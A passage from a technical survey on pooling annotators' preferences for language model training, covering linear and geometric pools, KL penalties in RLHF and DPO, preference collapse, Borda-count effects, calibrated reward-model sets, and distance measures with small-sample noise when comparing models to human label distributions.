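In Dütting and colleagues' formulation, π_i is the model that would result from training on labeler i's data alone. Training one model on all the data, with labeler i's examples weighted by w_i, gives the q that minimizes Σ_i w_i KL(π_i‖q), which is the linear pool of the π_i.

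The proposition assumes that every labeler's data contain the same inputs in the same proportions. If C answered a prompt twice as often as A and B did, C would get twice the weight of either on that prompt. The assumption also tends to fail within a text, because the input for each new token includes the tokens before it. Suppose one advertiser always writes "Beta Resort" and another always writes "Gamma Hotel". A model trained on both advertisers' data writes each name half the time and doesn't mix them, because only the first advertiser's data contain "Beta". If a developer instead pools the two advertisers' models token by token with fixed, equal weights, "Beta Hotel" and "Gamma Resort" each appear a quarter of the time.

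Dütting and colleagues saw this kind of mix-up when they pooled two models that advertised competing hotels. With weights near one half, the linear pool produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", which belonged to neither advertiser. The practical advantage of token-by-token linear pooling is that the developer can pick one model at random for each token and run only that one.

### Majority labels and full label distributions

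Training can reproduce the linear pool only if the data still contain the annotators' disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically reduce several annotators' votes to one majority label. If annotators split 60 to 40 between X and Y on each of 100 similar prompts, every majority label is X, so the model learns to give X almost always.

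If the developer instead keeps one randomly chosen vote per prompt, the data contain about 60 X's and 40 Y's. A model that cannot memorize individual prompts then learns to give X a probability of roughly 60%. Using the full distribution (0.60, 0.40) as the target gives the same average loss as random votes, without the sampling noise. Most of the distortion therefore comes from taking the majority before training, rather than from using single labels.

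Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared majority labels with full distributions on three classification tasks in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They trained a small classifier on fixed embeddings from a pretrained model and repeated the best configurations with ten random seeds. The KL columns show KL(p‖q) on test data, where p is the annotators' distribution and q is the classifier's.

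| Task | Examples | Annotators per example | KL, majority labels | KL, full distributions | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, full distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 3,113 | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 3,700 | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Ambiguous images | 1,103 | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

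The divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32% on the three tasks, or about 20% on average. The abstract gives 32% as the average, but only the image task reached that figure. Accuracy improved significantly on the first task and did not change significantly on the other two.

Some of this improvement is expected because the full-distribution loss minimizes KL(p‖q). The stronger evidence is that the classifiers' uncertainty tracked the annotators' more closely across examples. The correlation between their entropies rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the first task and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images. The experiment used small classifiers with three to ten categories, so it provides little evidence about how well a language model would learn a distribution over long answers.

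KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are both zero at q = p, so they have the same optimum when there is one target and the model is flexible enough to match it. The direction matters when there are several targets to combine, as with labelers' reports, or when the model cannot fit the target exactly. Singh and colleagues defend their choice of direction by arguing that KL(q‖p) would push the model toward a single answer. They incorrectly say that for p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), KL(q‖p) is smallest at q = (1, 0, 0), where it is 0.51.

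### Reinforcement learning on averaged rewards

RLHF uses the other direction of KL. For each prompt, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Combining the two terms turns the objective into

β log S − β KL(π‖π*), where π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / S

and S makes the probabilities sum to 1. By Gibbs' inequality, the best model is π*. It starts from the reference policy and multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β).

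Now let π_i be the best model for labeler i's reward r_i, with the same reference policy and β for everyone. If the developer trains on the average reward Σ_i w_i r_i instead, the best model is proportional to

π_ref(a) e^(Σ_i w_i r_i(a)/β) = Π_i ( π_ref(a) e^(r_i(a)/β) )^(w_i).

The right-hand side is proportional to the weighted geometric average of the π_i, so the trained model is their geometric pool. This is Dütting and colleagues' second proposition.

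If training on each labeler's rewards alone would reproduce that labeler's report, training on the average reward makes the warning the most probable response. Cross-entropy training on answers the three labelers wrote makes refusing the most probable instead. Developers usually apply both kinds of training to the same model, one after the other, so both directions of KL can shape it even if nobody chose either.

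### How the penalty determines the combining rule

The penalty measures the distance between the trained model and the reference policy, and the labelers do not appear in it. It nevertheless determines how their rewards combine. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, show this for penalties of the form

β Σ_a π_ref(a) f( π(a)/π_ref(a) ),

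where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the usual KL(π‖π_ref), and f(x) = −log x gives the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π). At the optimum for labeler i's reward, the slope of f satisfies

f′( π_i(a)/π_ref(a) ) = r_i(a)/β − c_i,

where the constant c_i makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging the rewards therefore averages these slopes. For the usual KL the slope is log x + 1, so the rule averages logarithms and gives the geometric pool. For the opposite direction the slope is −1/x, so the rule averages reciprocals:

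π(a) = 1 / ( Σ_i w_i/π_i(a) + c/π_ref(a) ).

Finding the constant c requires summing over every possible answer, which is not feasible for free text. Shi and colleagues drop c and rank answers by the weighted harmonic mean, 1/Σ_i w_i/π_i(a). They prove that this ranking still solves the related problem of finding the answer most likely under the reference policy among those whose average reward exceeds some threshold.

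Suppose again that each labeler's own model π_i equals their example report, and that the reference policy gives every answer one third. The penalties then lead to these models:

| Penalty | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), geometric mean | 0.28 | **0.38** | 0.34 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.18 | **0.49** | 0.33 |
| KL(π_ref‖π), exact optimum | 0.03 | **0.72** | 0.25 |
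| KL(π_ref‖π), harmonic mean | 0.07 | **0.56** | 0.36 |

The exact optimum for KL(π_ref‖π) is the Itakura–Saito aggregate with q as the first argument, and the harmonic mean is the power pool at α = −1. A divergence can behave differently as a penalty than as a measure of distance from the labelers. For example, minimizing the total Jensen–Shannon divergence from the three reports makes refusing the most probable option, at 43%, but using the same divergence as a penalty gives refusing 18%.

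With the usual KL penalty, the reference policy cancels out once the π_i are known, but with the opposite KL direction it does not. In that case, if the reference policy gave the full answer 80% and the other two answers 10% each, the same three models would combine to (0.03, 0.82, 0.15).

Some penalties, including total variation, allow no reliable combining rule because they let the separate models drop answers completely. Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Each of two labelers has a favorite answer that is worth 1 to them and −1 to the other. Of the two remaining answers, one is worth ½ to both labelers and the other is worth 0 to both. Without a penalty, each labeler's model gives only that labeler's favorite, so no way of combining the models can recover which remaining answer is the good compromise.

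Shi and colleagues use the geometric rule to combine separately trained models while they generate text, which lets a developer change the weight given to each model without retraining. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights, the geometric rule achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness and humor better, but it needs a new training run for every set of weights. In a separate test on safety data, they used the Jensen–Shannon and two other divergences as penalties, and the combination rules corresponding to those divergences generally beat parameter averaging. These experiments combined criteria rather than different people's judgments, and reward models scored the results.

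### Training on pooled reports

Park and colleagues combine the reports before training, so they don't choose a pool by accident. Their algorithm, POP-DPO (probabilistic opinion pooling DPO), is the two-answer method mentioned earlier. Each time a prompt comes up, it draws a new winner from the pooled probabilities and trains on the pair with DPO. The developer can use a power pool of any order α.

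The algorithm does not make the model reproduce the pooled probabilities. To see why, let p be the pooled probability of answer X. DPO gives each answer the score β log(π/π_ref), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability s that X beats Y. Because X is the preferred answer in a fraction p of the draws, the average loss is

−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

This is another cross-entropy, so it is smallest at s = p. The difference between the two scores must then equal log(p/(1 − p)), which means

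π(X)/π(Y) = ( π_ref(X)/π_ref(Y) ) × ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

The model's odds equal the reference policy's odds times the pooled odds raised to the power 1/β. With an even reference policy, the probability of X becomes:

| Pooled probability of X | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

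A small β also magnifies the difference between the pools. If only refusing and the warning are on the list, the linear pool gives refusing 49.8% and the geometric pool 42%. After training with β = 0.1, those shares become 48% and 3.5%.

The formula assumes that the reference policy stays fixed. If the developer replaced it with the latest model after each full round of training, every round would multiply the odds again. Even with β = 1, a pooled 60% would reach 77% after three rounds.

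Drawing new winners throughout training also matters. A developer who drew one winner per prompt and kept it would be training on a target of 0 or 100% for that prompt, and the disagreement would be preserved only through similar prompts with different winners. Putting p directly into the loss is simpler and gives the same average loss without sampling noise. The experiments in Park and colleagues' main text do not test POP-DPO.

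### Preference collapse

Halpern and colleagues describe a problem in which training amplifies majority views and reduces the variety of a model's answers. They call it preference collapse, a term from a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues. The formula for POP-DPO shows how this happens, and it also happens in ordinary RLHF. A reward model fitted to a 60–40 vote gives X a score only 0.41 higher than Y's. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 multiplies that gap by ten, which again gives X a 98% share.

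Setting β to 1 preserves the pooled share only if the reference policy gives the answers equal probability. If the reference policy gave X 10%, a pooled share of 60% for X would become 14%.

To preserve the share whatever the reference policy, a developer has to change the penalty. One option is to drop the reference policy and add the model's own entropy to the reward:

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − Σ_a π(a) log π(a) = log S − KL(π‖P), where P(a) = e^(r(a)) / S.

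Here S is the sum of e^(r(a)) over the answers. The best model is now P, the Plackett–Luce distribution for the reward, so a 60% vote stays at 60%. This is the idea behind the "matching regularization" that Xiao and colleagues propose.

Such a regularizer preserves whatever share the reward encodes, which may not be the linear pool's. If the developer fits one reward model to everyone's votes between refusing and giving the warning, the trained model refuses 49.8% of the time, whereas fitting one reward model per labeler and averaging them preserves the geometric pool's 42%. Dropping the reference policy also removes the KL penalty that keeps the model close to texts the reference policy would plausibly produce. An entropy bonus instead rewards spreading probability over all texts, including nonsense absent from the reward model's training data.

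### What single votes on pairs recover

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the labelers' reports or each labeler's rewards. But in most preference data, each pair of answers has only one vote, from an unidentified annotator. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that when annotators differ in ways the data do not record, RLHF on such votes ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is its average win rate against the other answers in the data, which is also why RLHF is sensitive to near-duplicates.

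*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adapts the result to DPO. With unlimited data, the loss is smallest when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives in the data, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so an answer with a higher actual win rate gets a higher score. This order applies to the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy.

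Suppose A, B and C choose between pairs of responses according to the Plackett–Luce model, and every pair is equally common. Refusing wins 54% of its comparisons, the warning 52% and the full answer 44%. The full answer came second in the linear pool with 33%, but here it comes last because C's strong preference for it affects only C's own votes, and A and B usually vote against it.

The order can also depend on how often the developer sampled each answer, and more data would not fix this. If the full answer made up less than about 4% of the sampled answers, the warning would rank above refusing, because refusing gains its lead by beating the full answer more often than the warning does. In a similar example from the paper, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

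The table compares training methods for the same three labelers, using an even reference policy and β = 0.1 (cross-entropy training has no β). For the linear pool, the developer extends POP-DPO to three answers by drawing pairs from the list and picking the winner of each pair in proportion to the two answers' pooled probabilities.

| Training method | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully |
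|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on answers that the labelers wrote | **0.44** | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| DPO on the linear pool of their reports | **0.94** | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning on their average reward | 0.03 | **0.74** | 0.23 |
| DPO on one vote per pair from a random labeler | **0.61** | 0.35 | 0.04 |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the right goal is the average of the labelers' rewards. Because a labeler's choices do not reveal the level of their rewards, the paper requires that adding a constant to one labeler's rewards not change the group's ranking. Only weighted sums of the rewards meet this condition, so it rules out using the worst-off labeler's reward as the goal, for example. The argument doesn't apply when a developer pools probability reports, because the level of the rewards then doesn't affect the result.

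The paper illustrates the gap between the average reward and the Borda count with summaries of three lengths:

| Annotator type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because they win 50.3% of their comparisons. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, DPO would produce a medium summary 36% of the time, while training on the average reward would do so less than 2% of the time. This effect is called "mediocrity promotion" in the paper. The medium summary is not obviously a bad choice, because a developer concerned about the worst-off annotator would also choose it. Its lowest reward is 1, while the lowest reward for each of the other two is 0.

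The paper also tests the idea on a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With rewards estimated for Republicans, Democrats and others, the Borda count ranks the third of four options first, although no group does. The average reward is highest for "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice. Changing the distribution from which alternatives are sampled by a total variation distance of 0.2 also changes the Borda winner. The question was chosen as an illustration, so the result does not show how often this happens.

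Procaccia and colleagues' two-labeler example showed that votes on pairs may not reveal the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous votes. In one of its proofs, everyone's rewards are multiplied by 100, and then all but 1% of the population is replaced with people who are indifferent between all the answers. The average reward stays the same, but every vote share now lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. With larger multipliers, the votes approach coin flips.

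If each annotator votes on two pairs and the developer knows which votes came from the same person, the developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people and correct DPO for part of the error. If every type of annotator votes on every pair, a modified DPO loss finds the average-reward model exactly, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

If labelers compared refusing with the warning, A, B and C would all choose refusing 2.6% of the time and all choose the warning 7.0%. The loss would discard the other 90% of the data. Among the unanimous cases, the odds of refusing are 0.37. The cube root of those odds is 0.72, which gives refusing a probability of 42%, the same as the geometric pool. The paper proves that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that finds the right model must ignore every pair on which labelers disagree.

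### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues preserve the disagreement among annotators by training several reward models, each with a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers X and Y, the total weight of the reward models that score X above Y equals the share of annotators who prefer X to Y. The calibration error is the average squared gap between these two numbers.

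Training a separate language model on each reward model, then choosing among them at random, can avoid preference collapse. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 between X and Y, and reward models with 60% of the weight score X higher. For each request, the developer picks a language model with probability equal to its reward model's weight. Users then get X 60% of the time, even if each language model always gives the answer its reward model scores higher. On a single pair, this is the linear pool of the annotators' votes.

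Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models is enough, because the number needed to bring the calibration error down to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so they build the set one model at a time. They fit the first model to the vote shares, fit each new one to the remaining error, and then readjust all the weights.

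They tested this with eight reward models per data set, all based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Data set | Pairs | Average annotators per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (simulated by models) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On held-out prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model on all four data sets. The gains leveled off at around six models. The models within each set ranked answers differently, but differed least on the Reddit summaries, the smallest data set.

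The comparison somewhat favors the sets because it counts only which answer a reward model prefers. A single model must then predict 0% or 100% for every pair, so its error on a 70–30 split is at least 0.09. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same model could predict 70% and have no error. Halpern and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that language models trained on a reward depend mainly on how it orders the answers. This approximation is good when β is small but weaker when β is close to 1.

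They also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the annotators far more than necessary, with a limited increase in error. This protects against extreme models, but it could also remove a real minority's view. If 90% of annotators always prefer X and 10% always prefer Y, a reward model that follows the minority disagrees with annotators nine times as often as one that follows the majority.

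Votes on pairs also don't determine what share of annotators puts each answer first. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts Y first. If the two rankings were Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y instead, every pair would still split 50–50, but half of the annotators would put Y first. A set of reward models that gives Y to nobody could therefore be perfectly calibrated to the pairwise votes of either population, even though half of the second population wants Y. Halpern and colleagues write that capturing such preferences would take richer feedback, like rankings or choices from longer lists. Probability reports over the whole list would also distinguish the two populations.

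## Measuring how far a trained model is from its labelers

After training a model on an aggregate, a developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between the model and the aggregate. The developer can use a different divergence from the one that produced the aggregate, but then a model that does exactly what the developer intended can score badly.

Suppose three models answer the dangerous prompt. The first reproduces the linear pool of the example reports, the second the geometric pool, and the third B's report. A tester could score them in at least three ways:

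| Model's distribution | Total variation from the linear pool | Average total variation from the labelers | Average KL(q‖P_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | **0** | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Geometric pool | 0.16 | 0.40 | **0.53** |
| B's report | 0.23 | **0.27** | 0.81 |

Each of the three models scores best on one measure. The second model matches the geometric pool exactly, which is ideal if that was its developer's target, but it scores worst on average total variation. The model that copies B scores best on that measure because total variation favors the majority.

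### Two models, one target

The choice of distance matters even when everyone agrees on the target. Suppose the target is the linear pool. Compared with the pool, model X shifts 15 percentage points of probability from refusing to the full answer, and model Y shifts 20 points from refusing to the warning.

| | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein-1 distance |
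|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.333 | | |
| Model X | 0.287 | 0.230 | 0.483 | **0.12** | 0.30 |
| Model Y | 0.237 | 0.430 | 0.333 | 0.17 | **0.20** |

X is closer by Jensen–Shannon because it misplaces less probability, but Y is closer by Wasserstein because its misplaced probability is one step along the list from where it belongs, compared with two for X. The Wasserstein result depends on the warning being halfway between the other answers. If the warning were at position 1.5, Y's distance would be 0.30, the same as X's.

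### What researchers use

Much of this work compares models with opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans and used the Wasserstein distance. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from international polls and used the Jensen–Shannon distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* lists these choices along with those of other studies, which used KL, Euclidean distance or correlation.

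*Reward Model Perspectives* uses Wasserstein for OpinionQA and Jensen–Shannon for PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, where the options have no order. It divides each distance by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, so that 1 is a perfect match. Both scores then range from 0 to 1, but they aren't directly comparable. Model Y, for example, scores 0.90 with Wasserstein and 0.79 with Jensen–Shannon, so a model that scores higher on OpinionQA than on PRISM may not fit Americans any better than it fits PRISM's participants.

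Wasserstein distance requires ordered answers, and survey answers don't always have an order. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) judge that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are truly ordered. One question asks whether men or women in high political office are more honest, with the answers "men", "women" and "no difference". In that order, "women" is closer to "men" than "no difference" is, which makes little sense.

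Some researchers therefore choose the distance question by question, as Williams and colleagues do. *Demographic Pluralism* reports three scores on GlobalOpinionQA: Jensen–Shannon distance, normalized Wasserstein distance, and a hybrid that uses Wasserstein only for questions whose answers have an order. Its method has a model write out the views of many demographic groups, then averages them. This gave a Jensen–Shannon distance 8 to 26% lower than an earlier method's, and the paper's conclusions hold under all three scores.

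Using two measures is a good check when they treat the order of the answers differently. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compares models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. Both ignore order, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

The tester must also decide how to get a probability distribution from the model and which answer format to use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that first-token probabilities, the frequencies of sampled answers and the percentages a model states when asked are three different quantities. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the order of three small models sometimes reversed when the same gender-related questions were asked as multiple choice, agreement scales or open questions.

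Total variation can also mislead if the model's probabilities don't sum to 1. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which 100 people answer each open question. One test computed total variation over only the answers people had given. The untrained model gave those answers almost no probability, so the formula returned about 0.5 when it should have returned nearly 1. Training lowered the average only to 0.45, which looks like little progress. Adding an "any other answer" option to hold the missing probability would have fixed the scale.

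In a second test, Jo had the model generate 100 answers per question, grouped the similar ones and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. The untrained model now had a distance of 1 on about 30% of questions. After training, it had a distance of 1 on 20% of unseen questions.

### When the measure changes the winner

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four language models play survey respondents from several countries, 300 per country, and compared three ways of prompting them. One prompt gave only the person's country. Another expanded a one-line persona into a profile, and the third assembled a detailed persona from a fixed list of attributes. The table shows results for Llama-2-13B on six questions from the World Values Survey:

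| Prompt | Wasserstein-1 distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.825 | 0.251 |
| Expanded persona | 0.780 | **0.189** |
| Detailed persona | **0.668** | 0.224 |

Across eight combinations of model and survey, the detailed persona had the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven and the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence in six. When Chae and colleagues divided each Wasserstein distance by the length of the question's scale, the detailed persona had the lowest distance in only six.

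The same thing happens with language models that act as judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a judge gives each of two answers a probability distribution over scores from 1 to 9, and the paper compares ways of turning the two distributions into a preference. With GPT-4o on the MT-Bench benchmark, comparing means and comparing quantiles both agreed with people 83.2% of the time. Comparing means gave a better estimate of how strongly people were divided, with a squared error of 0.097, compared with 0.118 for quantiles.

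Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on which side of 50% the judge's number falls, whereas the expected squared error is lowest when that number equals the true share. Wang and colleagues also computed accuracy on only the 1,132 pairs where people were unanimous, but squared error on all 1,814.

Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) also found that which training method looks best depends critically on the form of evaluation. Training on full label distributions did best under both kinds of evaluation, but only on large data sets with many good judgments per item. On other data sets, training on a mixture of single correct labels and distributions generally did best when the evaluation counted correct answers.

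Training a model with one measure and scoring it with another is not always harmful. Jo trained the same small Llama model on OpinionQA with cross-entropy and tested it with Wasserstein distance. The average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on unseen questions. The only method that did better, at 0.11, adjusted the untrained model's temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens its probabilities) for each question, using that question's survey results. Each question has a single target, and both measures are lowest when the model matches it, so lowering one usually lowers the other.

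### The Learning With Disagreements tasks

The longest-running attempt to settle on a measure is a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. The organizers release data sets with every annotator's label, and teams predict the distribution of labels for each item. The 2021 and 2023 editions scored those predictions with cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) explains that the third edition dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues (2024) had assessed several measures and shown that cross-entropy has counterintuitive properties. For yes-or-no labels, Rizzi and colleagues found the Manhattan distance (twice the total variation) and the Euclidean distance more suitable. For more than two labels, they found that the measures they analyzed had limits as a fair comparison.

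Cross-entropy can give a worse prediction a better (lower) score because it includes the annotators' own entropy. If annotators split 50–50 and a model predicts exactly that, its cross-entropy is 0.69. If annotators are unanimous and the model gives their label only 70%, its cross-entropy is 0.36. The annotators' entropy doesn't affect the ranking of two models on the same items, but it makes scores on different data sets incomparable.

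Cross-entropy also penalizes errors of the same size differently. If 20% of annotators say yes, predictions of 10% and 30% are both off by 10 points, but the first raises the cross-entropy by 0.044 above its minimum and the second by only 0.026. A prediction of 0% makes the cross-entropy infinite, so a single such item makes the model's average infinite.

The 2025 edition used the Manhattan distance for irony and for whether one sentence follows from another. It used the Wasserstein distance for sarcasm, which people rated from 1 to 6, and for paraphrases, which they rated from −5 to 5. Leonardelli and colleagues consider the new measures intuitive and robust, but point out that the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the scale. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and the best scores were 0.75 for sarcasm and 0.98 for paraphrases. Dividing these by the lengths of the scales,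 5 and 10, gives 0.15 and 0.10, which suggests that paraphrases were easier to predict, although the raw scores suggest the opposite.

The competition also asked teams to predict each annotator's answer. On irony, all but two teams predicted distributions at least as well as a baseline that always gives the most common distribution, but only the winner predicted individual answers significantly better than the corresponding baseline. A model can thus estimate fairly well how many people will find a reply ironic without being able to predict which people will.

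One team trained its model to minimize the Manhattan distance, which the competition used for scoring, and tied for first place on irony. But when each item has few annotators, this distance rewards a particular kind of error.

### Five annotators are a small sample

The irony data have about five annotators per item. Suppose exactly half of the population would call a reply ironic. Five annotators can't split evenly, and they may split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance. On average, a model that correctly predicts 50% will therefore appear to be 0.19 away from its labelers in total variation and 0.14 away in Jensen–Shannon distance.

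| Annotators per item | Average error of the observed share when the true share is 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

This noise also hides real differences between models. If the labeler population is evenly split and five annotators are sampled from it, any prediction between 40% and 60% has the same expected total variation from their labels as the correct prediction of 50%.

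If the true share is lopsided, the correct prediction can even score worse than a wrong one. Suppose 10% of people would call a reply ironic. All five annotators say no 59% of the time, and a model that predicts 0% then has a distance of zero. On average, that model has a distance of 0.100, while a model that correctly predicts 10% has a distance of 0.118. Scoring with total variation or the Manhattan distance therefore rewards a model for ignoring the 10% who would say yes. The cause is the same as in aggregation, where minimizing total variation leads to medians. Squared error and cross-entropy avoid this because their expected values are lowest at the true share.

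For squared Euclidean distance, the noise also has an exact correction. With n annotators and observed shares s(a), the tester subtracts

( 1 − Σ_a s(a)² ) / (n − 1)

from the squared distance on each item. For a model that predicts 50% when the true split is even, the results are as follows:

| Split of five annotators | Probability | Squared distance | Correction | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
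| 5 to 0, either way | 1/16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1, either way | 5/16 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 2, either way | 10/16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

The corrected distance averages exactly zero for a perfect model, as it should. It can be negative for single items, so the correction is useful only for averages over many items.

Other distances have no such simple correction, but a tester can estimate a noise floor by simulation. The tester assumes the model's predictions are exactly right, draws five simulated annotators per item from them, and records the average distance. Repeating this many times shows what a perfect model would score. If the real model's score is no higher, the data give no evidence that the model is wrong.

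Another reference point is the distance between two random halves of the people, which Williams and colleagues measure in the World Values Survey. This distance is roughly twice a perfect model's distance from the full sample, because each half has fewer people and both are noisy. A model can therefore be closer to the full sample than this without being suspiciously good.

Accuracy against a majority label has a ceiling for the same reason. If 60% of people favor one of two labels, the majority of five annotators chooses the other 32% of the time, so a model that always picks the true favorite is marked wrong on about 32% of such items. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides a classifier's error into a part that human disagreement makes unavoidable and a part that a better model could remove. Estimating the unavoidable part requires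 the true share of people who favor each label, because the shares observed among a few annotators make people look more united, on average, than they are. When opinion is evenly split between two labels, no model can match a randomly chosen person more than half the time, but the shares observed among five annotators give an average estimated ceiling of 69%.

The number of annotators needed depends on the purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that extra annotations can stop helping at a different point when matching a distribution than when ranking items by how uncertain people are. Language model judges can't easily make up for too few annotators, because their errors are correlated and a large panel may count for only a few independent votes.

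National surveys have far more respondents, so their sampling error is small for a whole country but can be large for a subgroup. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting subgroup sizes and uncertainty intervals, especially when two models differ by less than the uncertainty in the human data. Translation and question wording add errors that a larger sample would not remove.

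### Answers that disappear

A small average distance can hide an answer that the model never gives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes a group whose members choose three answers in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a model that predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). The total variation is only 0.1, although the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten chose. The table adds a second model with the same total variation that keeps all three answers:

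| Model | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | KL(P‖q), with P the people's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | Infinite |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Jensen–Shannon separates the two models on this question, but averaging over hundreds of questions would obscure the difference. KL(P‖q) is sensitive, but it will give false alarms if a tester estimates q from sampled answers. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, but less than a 1% chance of never appearing in the 500 samples per question that Williams and colleagues drew.

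A simpler check is to list the answers that people choose but the model almost never gives, with the share of people who choose each. The tester could also report the smallest ratio, across answers, of the model's share to the people's share, a measure that Brandt and colleagues propose for judging budgets. Both checks need a large human sample, because five annotators will usually miss a view that 10% of people hold.

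Free-text answers need a different approach because there is no fixed list of answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests measuring coverage, the fraction of human-supported views that the model expresses, and validity, the fraction of the model's views that people support. Reporting coverage alone would reward a model for producing as many views as possible, including some that nobody supports. Before computing either figure, the tester has to merge paraphrases so that two wordings of one view don't count twice.

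### Differences between groups

A model's overall prediction can also be accurate only because its errors for different groups cancel out. Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second say yes. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall rate of 50% exactly right, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6.

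Scoring each group separately catches this error, but a model can be close to every group and still make them too alike. To detect this, Chae and colleagues propose averaging the countries' distributions for each question and computing the countries' mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average. They do this for both the model and real respondents, then divide the model's figure by the real one. At 100%, the simulated countries differ from one another as much as the real ones do. Lower values mean the model flattens the differences, and higher values mean it exaggerates them.

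In the comparison of prompts, the detailed persona usually had the best distance scores, but it shrank the differences between countries the most in all eight combinations, to between 14% and 59% of their real size. The expanded persona produced differences of 44% to 99% of the real size, and the country-only prompt exaggerated them to between 184% and 501%. The detailed persona may shrink the differences because its attributes came from a list that did not depend on the country.

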